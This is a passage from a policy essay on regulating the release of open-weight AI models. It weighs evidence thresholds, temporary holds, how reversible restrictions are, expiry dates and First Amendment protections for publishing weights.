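In his first question, he counts closed models among existing tools. It would be better to count only tools that nobody can withdraw, as in other judgments of marginal risk.

By asking the second question, governments can avoid restrictions that achieve nothing. R Street's *Model Panic* similarly asks whether limiting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. But every country can answer that another would publish anyway, and if they all reason this way, none will restrict anything. A government should therefore also ask whether others would join a restriction, as they might for biological weapons.

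Buytaert's demand for clear evidence is the hardest part to defend, because requiring near certainty makes less sense the worse the possible catastrophe is. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of making a catastrophe much easier. If it does, the expected harm is 1,000 times the benefit of releasing it, and blocking would prevent a fifth of that harm. Blocking is then worthwhile if *p* × 0.2 × 1,000 is greater than 1, or *p* is above 0.5%. A government that waited until it was 90% sure would allow some releases where blocking would have prevented almost 180 times as much harm as the benefit lost.

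But officials could abuse this calculation to block almost any model by claiming a small chance, which nobody can check, of a large enough disaster. Buytaert's standard protects against that. A better compromise is to require less evidence for a short delay than for an indefinite ban. A credible warning from testers could justify holding a model for two months while others repeat the tests, and the government would need much stronger results to extend the hold.

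*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets a stricter limit, calling it irresponsible to release the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. It calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation before weights are released. If the evidence were clear, this limit and Buytaert's test would probably lead to the same decision on the first open model with that ability. They differ on the tenth such model, which Buytaert might allow because blocking it would change little.

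Most models would pass either test, so other rules matter too. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Such a duty leaves the decision to publish with the developer but requires more work before release.

### Whether a restriction is easy to reverse

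Governments can repeal restrictions quickly. The Commerce Department abandoned its 2025 rule after four months and lifted the Fable 5 order after less than three weeks. But a government cannot undo a release it has allowed. On its own, this difference favours restricting first when the risk is serious and further testing could settle whether to allow the release.

However, the effects of a restriction can outlast it. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Fable 5 order, advertising access without borders, and that a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither developer could have built its model that quickly in response to the order, but customers who felt cut off had alternatives immediately. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's strategy as giving away the weights, selling the products around them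 and profiting from the resulting dependence. If American restrictions pushed foreign developers towards those products, repealing the restrictions would not bring those developers back.

Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access for everyone, because developers would have to check who their users were. The controls would also do little about misuse at home. It recommends deciding model by model. That would limit the damage from a mistaken restriction, since developers could still publish other models.

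Restrictions can also last because nobody has a strong reason to end them. Officials who allow a disastrous release will get the blame, while few people will notice the research that a restriction prevented. A restriction should therefore expire on a set date unless the government presents new evidence for renewing it.

In the United States, the courts may require some protection for publishers. Some people who submitted public comments before NTIA wrote its report argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers publishing weights, as it has covered some computer code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. A firm deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a judge would also make mistaken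 restrictions easier to reverse.

Lawmakers would still have to choose what happens if officials miss the deadline. If the developer may then publish, an understaffed agency could let out a dangerous model by being slow. If the restriction continues, the agency could block a harmless model indefinitely by never finishing its tests. For most models, mistakenly allowing publication would do less harm than mistakenly blocking it, but if testers have credibly linked a model to biological weapons, the restriction should continue while a court orders the agency to decide.
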